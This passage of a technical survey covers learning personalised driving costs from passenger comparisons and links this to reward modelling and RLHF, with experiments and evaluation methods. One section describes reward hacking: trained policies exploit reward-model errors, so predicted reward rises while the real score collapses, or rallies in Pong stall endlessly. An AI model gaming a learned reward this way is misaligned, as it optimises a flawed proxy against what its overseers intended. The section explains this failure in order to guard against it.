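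The researchers grouped the drivers by style and checked whether the model's driving fell into the right group. For two people left out of this training, it did so on 10 of 12 routes, compared with 3 and 4 for an earlier method that uses preference weights. Evaluators rated the similarity between the model's driving and these people's own at 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. Like the results of *Driving Like Yourself*, these measure how closely the model matches a person's driving, not whether that person would like it as a passenger. A profile could still be a starting point for a method that learns what passengers like by asking them.

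| Method | What a new passenger provides | What the method aims for | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation with a virtual decision maker | Up to 50 comparisons between laps | The driving the passenger chooses | A simulated passenger |
| Emotion scores | 256 rides of up to a minute | A high mean emotion score | Simulated passengers |
| Style slider | A slider position | A chosen level of aggressiveness | The researchers, from simulated drives |
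| Driver profile | A questionnaire | The passenger's own driving style | Evaluators comparing drives |

### When tastes change

All the fits described so far weight old and new answers equally. *Preference-Adaptive Control* states this as an assumption and suggests discounting older comparisons if tastes change. One way to do this is to multiply each answer's contribution to the log-likelihood by $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of answers given after it.

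Suppose a passenger picks the slow pass A ten times and then, after their taste changes, picks the quick pass B ten times. With equal prior odds and no discounting, the careful weights (1, 1, 2) still have a 57% probability against the hurried weights (2, 1, 1). Discounting older answers with $\gamma=0.9$ lowers that probability to 10%. But the discounted answers together never count for more than ten new ones, however many the passenger gives. With so little data, the discount should be mild unless recent answers clearly contradict earlier ones.

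Being in a hurry on the way to work is a recurring situation rather than a change in taste, so it belongs in the context the weights depend on. The passenger can tell the car about it. *Drive My Way*, for example, accepts instructions such as "I'm in a rush" in addition to the long-term profile.

A passenger's preferences may even switch during one manoeuvre. Basu gives the example of a passenger who first wants to let another car merge, then becomes frustrated with its driving and wants to overtake. In separate comparisons, this switch would look like noise, so Basu asks for comparisons in linked series and learns two sets of weights from them. In the user study, the two sets did not differ significantly for individual participants, so there is little reason yet to use a passenger's few answers to detect such switches.

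### What a passenger should be able to change

A passenger's comparisons reflect how the ride feels to them, but a close pass also puts a cyclist at risk. The passenger can decide on comfort and moderate trade-offs between comfort and time, but collision avoidance, road boundaries, traffic law and minimum distances to other people should stay fixed.

Theiner and colleagues separate the two in this way. Their passenger changes only the five weights on acceleration and jerk, while constraints keep the car on the road and within the limits of its tires' grip. In STAGE, the style slider changes the distance to other vehicles. In *Drive My Way*, a style instruction can change the weight on safety and the minimum time to collision. When Wang and colleagues gave an aggressive instruction in emergency-braking scenarios, the driving score of one profile fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. The other three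 reported profiles lost 0.9 to 2 points.

Fixing the weight on safety is not enough if the other weights can grow. *Preference-Adaptive Control* gives collision risk a fixed weight of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the passenger's costs. The weight on speed starts at a third of that share, or 0.17, and rises to 0.49 for Alice with high susceptibility, so speed becomes almost three times as important relative to collision risk. Those rides had the lowest average minimum time to collision of all nine combinations, 1.55 seconds.

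The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the team fixes the clearance weight at 2 and a passenger in a hurry raises the delay weight to 2. The slow pass A then costs 2.0 and the quick pass B costs 1.9, so the car passes close. A hard limit works better. If the planner discards every trajectory whose lack of clearance exceeds 0.5 when the obstacle is a cyclist, it can't choose B, whatever weights the passenger has set. Passengers could still ask for more clearance than the minimum.

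The adjustable weights also need limits, since an extreme preference for comfort could make the car brake too gently or block traffic. If the team offers five levels for each of three weights, it can test all 125 combinations in simulation before any passenger rides in the car.

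## How this relates to reward modelling

In reward modelling, people compare pairs of behaviours, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. A policy learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. A policy is a rule, usually another neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The reward model does the same job as a driving cost with the sign reversed, and researchers fit both with the same loss.

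### People, a reward model and a policy

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this approach up to video games and simulated robots. Their system runs three processes at once. The policy acts in a simulator and learns to increase the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of that behaviour for a person to compare. It also trains the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far. As the policy improves, people compare new kinds of behaviour.

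On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. People needed three to five seconds per comparison, so even the longest task took about five hours of their time.

Two of the experiments used Enduro, a racing game. When contractors compared clips of ordinary play, they tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars. Random exploration rarely led to a successful pass, so the policy trained on these comparisons beat one trained by the same type of algorithm on the game's own score. The researchers also taught the car to stay level with other cars, using about 1,300 comparisons they made themselves. It did so much of the time but went wrong when the background changed. The reward model worked from screen images, so scenery could affect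 its output, but scenery does not affect a cost built from delay and clearance.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned reward modelling into a general research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They separate the reward model, which learns what to achieve, from the policy, which learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Learning a driving cost from comparisons depends on the same two assumptions and divides the work in the same way, with the cost function in place of the reward model and the planner in place of the policy.

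### The same loss, with more to train

Christiano and colleagues give each time step a predicted reward $\hat r$ and add these up over the clip to get $R$. The probability that a person prefers clip A is

$$P(A)=\frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A)+\exp R(B)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)}.$$

Substituting $R=-C$ gives the Bradley–Terry formula for costs. The loss is the logistic loss from the linear fit, without the regularisation term. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning rewards from preferences, uses the same loss.

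The gradient shows where the two methods differ. For a cost with parameters $\psi$, one comparison contributes

$$(p-y)\left(\frac{\partial C(B)}{\partial\psi}-\frac{\partial C(A)}{\partial\psi}\right).$$

The derivative of a linear cost with respect to its weights is the list of features, so the expression becomes $(p-y)\,d$, as before. The last layer of a reward network is typically a weighted sum too, but the answers also train the earlier layers, which compute its inputs. A linear cost is therefore a reward model with fixed features and one trainable layer.

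Training the earlier layers makes the loss non-convex and overfitting more likely. Christiano and colleagues average the outputs of several networks, usually three, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from $p$ to $0.05+0.9p$. If the costs differ by 5 and the rater picks the worse trajectory, that answer adds 5.0 to the ordinary loss but only 2.9 to the adjusted one, so a single mistake distorts the fit less. A linear fit can use the same adjustment, but its loss is then no longer convex.

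Fitting a reward for each time step is also difficult because a rater's answer doesn't show which moment mattered. If a rater prefers the slow pass A because of the clearance at one moment, the fit needs many comparisons to locate that moment. A clearance feature already contains that information. Comparing single frames would remove the ambiguity, but in the robot tasks it would have taken significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

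### Adding one learned feature

The design of Katz and colleagues lies between the two approaches, with one learned feature added to four hand-written ones:

$$r(x)=w_{\text{hand}}\cdot\phi_{\text{hand}}(x)+w_{\text{net}}\,\phi_{\text{net}}(x).$$

The network receives the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. It has one hidden layer of 100 units, which gives it about 600 parameters. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight $w_{\text{net}}$ limits how much the learned feature can change the reward at any moment. Other designs could limit a learned feature in the same way.

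Each participant first answered 100 questions, which the algorithm chose using only the hand-written features. The researchers trained the network on 70 of these answers and adjusted the weights at intervals. Seventy answers are too few to determine 600 parameters, and the result depends on the random starting values, so they repeated the training 40 times for each person and kept the five networks that best predicted the other 30 answers. The accuracy gains described earlier are averages over those five. They also tried learning more than one feature, but the extra features were redundant and did not improve the results significantly.

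With only the hand-written features, the trajectory with the highest reward, out of 10,000, was almost the same for every participant but one. With the learned feature added, it varied from person to person. These trajectories all stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except the one for the participant whose accuracy had not improved. Some of the variation could be noise from fitting so many parameters to so few answers. A team could test this by asking each person to choose between their own highest-reward trajectory and someone else's, without telling them which is which.

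Because the network had only four inputs, the researchers could examine it by plotting its output while changing one or two inputs at a time. For one participant, the feature was highest when the car drove straight, and it dropped close to the other car and outside the lanes. The best position was just to the left of the other car. The plot was the same in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two. After the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing or shrinking, this participant's feature was higher when the car was ahead. The plots revealed a flaw in the inputs that an accuracy figure would not have shown. This kind of inspection is much harder when a network takes camera images.

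### A Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum

Another intermediate design keeps the hand-written features but drops the weighted sum. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) models the reward as an unknown function of the features, $R(\tau)=f(\phi(\tau))$, and estimates $f$ with a Gaussian process. Theiner and colleagues also used a Gaussian process, but applied it to planner settings instead of trajectory features.

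The method assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The main part of its similarity formula is

$$k(A,B)=\exp\big(-\theta\,\lVert\phi(A)-\phi(B)\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\theta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\theta=1$, the slow pass A and the quick pass B have a similarity of 0.54, while A and stop-and-wait have 0.23. An answer about A therefore changes the estimate for B more than the estimate for stop-and-wait. This lets the function bend. For the rater whose dislike of delay stops growing at 1.0, a Gaussian process, unlike a linear cost, can learn this from answers about long delays without changing its estimates for short ones much.

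Only differences in reward affect the answers, so the researchers fix the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero. They predict answers with the normal distribution function instead of the logistic one and choose questions by information gain. An approximation lets them calculate the gain directly, without drawing many sample functions for every pair. They also prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the lowest possible score.

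In a driving simulation, simulated raters answered up to 200 questions. When their true reward was a quadratic function of the four features, the Gaussian process predicted their choices better than a linear model did. The linear model learned faster when the true reward was linear, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Choosing questions by information gain worked significantly better than choosing them at random.

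The test with real people used a kind of mini-golf instead of driving. Ten people taught a robot arm to play it with eight targets, each worth a different score that was not given to the robot. The only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods and five random test questions.

| Method | Correct on test questions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1–9) |
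|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

This game is hard for a linear reward because a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme of both, so it can never favour a target in the middle. Adding the squares of speed and angle as features would let a linear reward peak in the middle, which would have made it a stronger baseline. The experiment does show how badly a weighted sum performs when the true reward is not linear in the features.

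The method needs the number of features to be small. Suppose two trajectories differ by 0.5 in every feature. For $\theta=1$, their similarity is 0.47 with three features but only 0.03 with 14, so in the second case the model would learn almost nothing about one trajectory from an answer about the other. A smaller $\theta$ would raise the similarity but also make the function less flexible. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues list computation in high dimensions as a limitation and note that someone still has to design the features.

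### Linear costs and reward networks compared

| | Linear cost with a planner | Reward network with a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed | 15 to 150 per person in driving-simulator studies | 700 to 5,500 per task in the games and robot simulations |
| Inspection | Read the weights and calculate any trade-off | Plot the output for chosen inputs and test many cases |
| Correction | Change a weight | Collect more answers and retrain |
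| Active querying | Information gain, using samples of the weights | Disagreement among several networks |
| What optimises the function | A planner that ranks candidates or solves a short-horizon problem | A policy trained over many simulated steps |
| Exposure to errors | Limited by the available trajectories | High, especially if the reward model stays fixed during training |

The comparison counts come from different tasks, so they don't show how many comparisons a reward network would need to learn a driving style. But a network that starts from images must learn what clearance is before it can learn how much someone values it, and a passenger who has to take two rides for every comparison cannot provide 1,300 of them.

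Active querying is also less reliable when the reward function is a neural network. Christiano and colleagues generate ten times as many pairs as they need and show people those on which their networks' predictions vary most. A pair is a good candidate if three networks put the probability that a person prefers trajectory A at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but not if all three put it at 0.5, even though each network is then unsure. This avoids pairs of identical trajectories, as information gain does, but three networks represent the possible reward functions far more crudely than 1,000 samples represent a handful of weights. On some tasks, the method did worse than choosing questions at random. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes choosing questions by expected information gain as the ideal and as an important research challenge.

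### Why a trained policy finds more errors

A learned reward is most accurate for behaviour like that in the comparisons. A policy trained to raise this reward can move far from that behaviour and reach cases that the model wrongly scores highly, which is a form of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari game in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new policy. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a reward model trained only on early comparisons in Pong sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored, so the rallies went on endlessly.

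Leike and colleagues say that reward hacking through errors in the reward model may be the greatest weakness of reward modelling. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduces the problem, because people see the strange behaviour and reject it. A car company can do this in a simulator, but on the road the car has to act before a rater can reject what it does.

A planner also exploits errors in the learned cost, as it did when it chose to brake hard in the earlier example with a harshness weight of zero. But it can choose only from its candidates, and the team can remove the dangerous ones beforehand. A longer list of candidates gives the planner more chances to pick a trajectory whose learned cost is too low. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest error in a candidate's favour would average 1.7 standard deviations in a list of 15 and 3.1 in a list of 700.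 The real difference is probably smaller, because neighbouring trajectories usually have similar errors.

A planner that ranks a list of candidates also avoids what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap, because it always finds the lowest-cost candidate on the list. The gap arises when a policy fails to learn the behaviour that the reward favours, even if the reward is right. This can happen because the policy explores too little or stops improving too early.

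These risks depend both on what optimises the cost function and on whether the function is linear or a neural network. A team can train a policy on a linear cost, or use a neural network to rank a planner's candidate trajectories.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback in driving

Researchers have applied these ideas to driving, but they don't always collect human feedback as comparisons. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a system developed partly at the carmaker Li Auto. It starts with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible trajectory in several steps. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to make the model drive more aggressively.

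TrajHF gives a generated trajectory a higher reward the closer it is to one that a human drove in the same scene, rather than using a reward network trained on comparisons. The average distance and the distance at the end point count equally. For each scene, the model generates eight trajectories, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Another term in the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The 4,489 recorded clips show driving labelled as aggressive. Records of drivers taking over from the system helped identify scenes where style matters, such as using the opposite lane to overtake a slow vehicle. Software then marked the key moments, and people checked a random sample.

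This design has no learned reward for the policy to exploit. But it can only score trajectories in scenes that have a suitable recording, so it is closer to imitation than to reward modelling.

Human raters took part only in the evaluation. The researchers selected 199 scenes where the original model clearly departed from the requested driving style. Five professional annotators compared trajectories in these scenes without knowing which model had produced them, and chose the one that better matched the requested style. They judged the model trained by reinforcement learning to be at least as good as the original 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on the same clips by supervised learning. The annotators judged aggressiveness, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer to ride with the trained model.

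The training also made the generated trajectories less varied, with the paper's diversity score falling from 0.36 to 0.26 on the aggressive test clips. That could hurt a planner that relies on the model for its candidates. TrajHF's score of 94 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark appears to come from the trajectory generator before this training, so it is little evidence of the value of human feedback.

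Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, train a reward model on comparisons. Their system takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. It learned from 200 invented scenarios, each described by 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. Two people from a college population chose the more ethically appropriate outcome from each pair they were shown. The policy's reward combined the reward model's score (weighted 0.7) with a fixed safety term (weighted 0.3).

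The researchers measured how often the policy's action matched a written rule to minimise pedestrian casualties. The policy trained with human feedback matched it in 42.5% of 40 test scenarios. A version trained without human feedback peaked at 90.3%, but that doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 40, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. During training with human feedback, the learned reward levelled off while the true measure of casualties avoided kept getting worse.

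Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the model learned this preference faithfully. That may be partly right. Nobody had asked the raters to apply the casualty rule, so disagreeing with it is not in itself an error. But the policy swerved right and never left, although swerving left was correct in half of the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction doesn't obviously explain this difference, so the training may have failed. Checking how well the reward model predicts the two raters' answers on other pairs would help separate these explanations.

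The policy was also unnecessary in this experiment. Each scenario required a single choice among three actions, so a program could have scored all three and taken the best. Mbrice and colleagues kept reinforcement learning because they intend to extend the system to decisions over several time steps.

### Learning from takeovers

Drivers who take over from an automated system provide feedback without answering any questions. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recorded takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. A takeover suggests that something was wrong with the car's driving but doesn't show what the car should have done. The driver may have intervened without need or reacted late, and copying a late reaction can teach the car to react late too.

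The researchers built a list of alternatives for each moment before a takeover. They moved the driver's correction forward in time by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and added 32 of the car's own plans, each with three random variations. A neural network then learned to score these trajectories in two ways. It learned to pick the candidate closest to what the vehicle actually did, with little weight on the six seconds before a takeover. For those six seconds, it also learned to score the recorded trajectory $\tau^*$ below the alternatives, using the loss

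$$\log\big(1+\exp(s(\tau^*)-\tilde s)\big),$$

where $s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded trajectory and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average score of the alternatives. The researchers call this unpaired preference learning, because nobody states which alternative is better. But the formula is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss for an answer that the average alternative beats the recorded trajectory. If the recorded trajectory scores 0.5 higher, the loss is 0.97, the same as for a surprising answer about A and B.

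The scorer only improves the examples from which the driving model learns; it does not drive the car. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate trajectory replaces the recorded one as the example to imitate if it scores more than 0.1 higher. The recorded trajectory is kept in all other cases. This replaced about a third of the examples from before takeovers.

The researchers tested the models in difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A drive succeeded if it passed automated checks, mainly for collisions with other road users, obstacles and kerbs.

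| Training method | Successful drives, out of 587 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 416 (70.9%) |
| Choosing only among the model's own 32 plans | 431 (73.4%) |
| Imitating the recordings | 442 (75.3%) |
| Optimising the driving model directly against the fixed scorer | 454 (77.3%) |
| Replacing selected examples with the scorer's choices | 479 (81.6%) |

The last two rows compare ways of using a learned scorer. The driving model improved less when the researchers changed it directly to raise its score than when the scorer chose from a prepared list. They attribute this to the changing model producing trajectories unlike those used to train the scorer, which made the scores unreliable. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the better method also kept the recordings as examples in normal driving. Still, it is the closest comparison here between selecting from a list and optimising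 freely, and it used a driving task. The contents of the list also mattered, since the scorer helped much less when it could choose only among the model's own plans.

On ordinary expert driving, the scorer's choice was on average 1.56 metres from the human's path over six seconds, while the closest available candidate was 0.33 metres away. This gap may be another reason to limit the scorer's influence.

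In a separate test, the unpaired loss led to more successful drives than a paired loss (81.4% against 76.3%). This doesn't mean that unpaired feedback is better than real comparisons, because the paired version assumed that the recorded trajectory was better than the car's own plan, which is often wrong just before a takeover. The simulation was also limited because other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, and no passenger judged the comfort of the ride.

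| System | Human feedback used in training | What the main test measured | Raters who compared trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajHF, by Li and colleagues | Recorded drives labelled as aggressive | Match with an aggressive style | Five, only in the evaluation |
| Ethical Decision Head, by Mbrice and colleagues | Comparisons of outcomes | Agreement with a rule that minimises casualties | Two, only in training |
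| Takeover scorer, by Ren and colleagues | Real takeovers by drivers | Simulated drives that passed safety checks | None |

None of the three trained a reward model on people's comparisons of driving and then asked people whether they preferred the new driving. Small simulator studies have done this with the simpler linear methods, and people did prefer the new driving.

### Hand-built or learned features

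The case for learned features is that designers can't list everything people care about. In Katz and colleagues' study, four hand-written features gave nearly everyone the same best trajectory. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. In Huang and colleagues' planner, the learned descriptions of how road users interact mattered more than letting the weights vary between scenes.

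The argument against networks is that an engineer cannot easily predict how a network will rank trajectories. With weights of (1, 1, 2), reducing lack of clearance by 0.1 always makes up for an extra 0.2 of delay. These weights may not match the raters' true values, particularly if some features rise and fall together, but the engineer knows how the car will trade clearance against delay. If the weights depend on context, the trade-off is harder to follow, though the engineer can still calculate it for any given context. In a network, the trade-off can change with any detail of the input. Leike and colleagues say an advantage of reward modelling is that people who understand the reward know what the policy is optimising, but this helps only if people can understand the reward model.

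Hand-built features can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed. A lane-keeping feature that penalises moving aside for a stopped vehicle is wrong, even though it is easy to read. Such mistakes are easier to find and fix when the cost function can be inspected, but only if someone looks for them.

A single passenger gives few answers, so a linear cost is the better choice, perhaps with one learned feature whose influence is capped. A company with many thousands of answers or takeovers can train a network, but using that network to rank trajectories that have already passed fixed safety checks is safer than training a policy freely against it.

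Asking raters the same question more than once can show whether a learned feature is worth trying. Suppose raters repeat their answer 82% of the time. If their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, they choose the option they usually prefer about 90% of the time, so a perfect model would predict about 90% of their answers. A linear cost that predicts only 75% is then probably missing something, such as a feature, a nonlinear effect or an effect of context. If raters repeat their answer only 63% of the time, even a perfect model would predict about 75%, so a network would have nothing more to learn from those pairs.

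## Testing the learned cost and the ways it fails

A learned cost can predict most of the raters' answers and still make a car drive badly, so the team needs more than one test. The easiest test uses comparisons that the team kept out of the fit, and the most demanding one lets the planner drive using the learned cost. Each harder test catches some faults that the easier ones miss.

### Accuracy on held-out scenes

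The first test is to count how often the raters chose the trajectory with the lower learned cost. The team has to hold out whole scenes for this, because a flexible model can predict single held-out pairs by memorizing which trajectories did well in a scene, and that doesn't help in a new scene. Suppose the training data show that, in one scene, raters preferred the slow pass A to the quick pass B, and B to stop-and-wait. If the test set compares A with stop-and-wait in that scene, the model can get it right just by having memorized that A did well and waiting did badly.

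Errors on pairs from the same scene also tend to be correlated, for example because the same feature is missing from all of them. If 1,682 test pairs come from 92 scenes and errors within a scene have a correlation of 0.1, the measured accuracy is about as uncertain as if it came from 620 independent pairs.

Accuracy does not measure how confident the predictions are. The team can check that confidence by grouping the test answers by predicted probability. Trajectories with a predicted probability of 0.62 should be preferred in about 62 of 100 comparisons. If they are preferred in 80, the scale of the weights is probably too small, even if the ranking is right.

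### The Reasonable Crowd

The Reasonable Crowd study ran this kind of test with real raters. The researchers created 576 simulated trajectories through 92 scenes. Sixty-five crowd workers watched pairs of videos from the same scene and picked the more reasonable driving, giving 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. The scenes were sunny, used two simple maps, and had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

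The features were violations of 14 hand-written rules, such as staying in lane, keeping clear of other vehicles and avoiding collisions. Each rule has a score that is zero when the car obeys it and rises with the severity of the violation. The trajectories broke four rules on average, and only about 4% broke none, so raters usually had to choose between two trajectories that both broke rules.

The researchers used all the answers to give each trajectory a Bradley–Terry score, and treated the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as the better one. They then trained several models to predict the better trajectory from the differences in the 14 violation scores. These included logistic regression, which amounts to a linear cost, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent thresholds and interactions between rules. A planner could not minimise the forest's output,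 because the forest only compares pairs of trajectories, but it helps to show how much a linear cost misses.

They also tested a rulebook, a priority ordering of the same 14 rules. Experts wrote it without seeing the data. To compare two trajectories, the method finds the most important rule each one breaks and picks the trajectory whose rule has the lower priority. If that rule is the same for both, it picks the one with the smaller violation. Some rules, such as clearance on the left and on the right, have no order between them. This left 118 pairs of trajectories undecided, and the researchers used a small decision tree for those.

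They tested each model on scenes left out of its training. The table groups the pairs by how strongly the raters agreed.

| Raters in the majority | Pairs | Logistic regression | Random forest | Rulebook with decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 54.3% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.3% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 70.6% | 75.7% | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 80.8% | 82.7% | 75.4% |
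| Over 90% | 763 | 90.4% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| **All pairs** | **1,682** | **79.1%** | **82.3%** | **78.4%** |

The rulebook alone was right on 78.9% of the pairs it could decide. The overall figures have a margin of error of two to three points, so the study does not establish that logistic regression is better than the rulebook. The median rater agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time. About 70% of raters were more accurate than logistic regression and 61% were more accurate than the forest, although raters had a slight advantage because their own answers counted toward the verdicts.

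The rows of the table are more useful than the total. A wrong prediction does little harm when raters are almost evenly split, but noise is unlikely to explain an error when more than 90% of them agree. Logistic regression got about 73 of the 763 pairs with that much agreement wrong. A team should watch the videos of those 73 or so pairs first, because they may reveal a missing or badly defined feature.

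### Weighted sums and strict priorities

Accuracy also counts every error equally, however serious it is. In one pair, the car hit a vehicle in one trajectory and a pedestrian in the other. Of 34 raters, 29 preferred the trajectory that hit the vehicle. Logistic regression and the random forest ranked the one that hit the pedestrian as better. The rulebook got this pair right because its highest priority is avoiding collisions with pedestrians.

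A weighted sum can make this mistake because several smaller violations can outweigh a serious one. Suppose hitting a pedestrian adds 3 to the cost and hitting a vehicle adds 2. If the trajectory that hits the vehicle also leaves its lane and passes too close to other cars, adding another 1.5, its total cost is 3.5, so the planner chooses the trajectory that hits the pedestrian. About 14% of the pairs in the study included a collision. The researchers suggest that giving these pairs more weight in the fit could make the models prioritize safety more, but this would not guarantee the right order in every case.

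Strict priorities have the opposite fault. In another pair, one trajectory passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other crossed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 raters preferred the second. The rulebook ranked the first higher, because keeping to the correct side has priority over clearance, however small the violation. The researchers suggest learning a threshold from data and ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule that fall below it.

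A rulebook is also hard to extend by hand. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, and each pair can have one of three relations, so there are up to $3^{91}$ (about $2.6\times10^{43}$) possible rulebooks. It is more practical to give strict priority to a few rules, such as not hitting people, and use learned weights for the rest.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Accuracy does not say what to do with "about equal" answers. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) includes them. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, to a set of comparisons:

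$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the cost and the rater rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank oppositely. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the cost, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only by the rater. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% gives 0.6. If a rater calls 10 of 100 pairs equal, and the cost matches 72 of the other 90 answers and contradicts 18, TAC is $54/\sqrt{90\times100}$, or 0.57. Even a cost that matched all 90 would score only 0.95, because a learned cost hardly ever gives two trajectories exactly the same value.

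*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested whether this score helps people tune a reward by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. An expert had chosen the better landing in 148 pairs of videos, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants saw the total reward of both trajectories in each pair. Six also saw the TAC score.

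The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. The agents landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with TAC and 20% for the group without it, a statistically significant difference. But the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. For the five people without TAC, a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 points imply, apart from rounding, that one person's weights always worked and the other four's never did. The group with TAC reported a 30% lower workload, but tuning was slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without.

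The researchers therefore turned TAC into a loss, called Soft-TAC, from which an algorithm can learn the weights. Let $x$ be the cost of the rejected trajectory minus the cost of the chosen one. The loss for one answer is

$$1-\tanh(\alpha x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in cost. With $\alpha=0.5$, it equals $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer the rater gave. At $x=0$, Soft-TAC and the logistic loss both have a slope of 0.5 in size. At $x=-5$, where the cost strongly contradicts the rater, the slope is 0.99 for the logistic loss but only 0.013 for Soft-TAC.

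Soft-TAC therefore almost ignores answers that strongly contradict the current weights. This helps if those answers are mistakes, but it is risky if they come from rare, important cases, such as the choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle. The loss is also no longer convex, so the fit can depend on the starting weights.

### Learning racing styles

The same researchers tested Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. To learn a reward for fast driving, they labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time, drawn from 56 recordings of the game's built-in drivers. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed. They then trained agents on the resulting rewards and tested the agents with all 552 cars in the game.

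| Source of the progress weight | Weight | Average lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Logistic loss | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Some pairs contradicted the others, and their large gradients under the logistic loss limited the progress weight. Those pairs had little effect under Soft-TAC, so the weight kept rising. Because the other weights were fixed, a larger progress weight made everything else count for less.

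For aggressive and timid driving, the researchers labelled 118 pairs using indicators such as collisions and leaving the track, and learned the weights on overtaking and collisions. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive reward had an overtaking weight of 2.7 and almost no penalty for collisions. Its agents left the track significantly more often than those trained with the logistic loss or the default reward, but they did not finish in significantly better positions. The timid reward had a collision weight of 2.4, compared with 0.8 from the logistic loss. Its agents overtook and collided less than those with the default reward, and stayed on the track more.

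The two styles were clearly different, but the labels came from lap times and behavioural indicators, so the experiment does not show whether people would like either style. The aggressive reward also shows why a team should inspect the weights as well as the agreement score. A collision weight near zero can fit the comparisons and still be unacceptable on a public road.

### Inspecting weights and planned trajectories

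An engineer can judge the weights most easily as trade-offs in physical units. Suppose that in the running example 0.1 of delay corresponds to one second and 0.1 of lack of clearance to ten centimetres. With the careful weights (1, 1, 2), the car accepts a delay of two seconds to gain ten centimetres of clearance. Refitting the cost on different halves of the scenes shows whether this trade-off is stable.

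Inspecting the learned weights can't show whether the code computes a feature correctly. It can also cause false alarms, because very different weights can lead to the same driving.

The team therefore next tests the plans that the weights produce, by running the planner on held-out scenes with both the learned cost and the old hand-tuned one. In the scenes where the two plans differ, raters choose between them without knowing which is which. To detect a 60% preference for the new plans, the team needs about 194 independent answers (at 5% significance and 80% power). The team should also report the share of scenes in which the plans differ, since even a clear preference matters little if it applies to only 1% of scenes.

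If raters dislike a plan, the problem may be the list of candidates rather than the cost. Phan-Minh and colleagues distinguished the two by finding the candidate closest to what the expert driver did. On a measure that combines distance in metres with a penalty for differences in heading, that candidate was 0.31 away from the expert's trajectory on average, while the one their planner chose was 1.22 away. The list therefore usually contained a trajectory much closer to the expert's than the one chosen, so better scoring could have reduced the difference.

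### Closed-loop driving

A single plan does not show how errors build up. A car that plans to stay slightly too close to the vehicle ahead may end up where every candidate trajectory is bad. A closed-loop test can reveal this because each plan starts where the previous one left the car.

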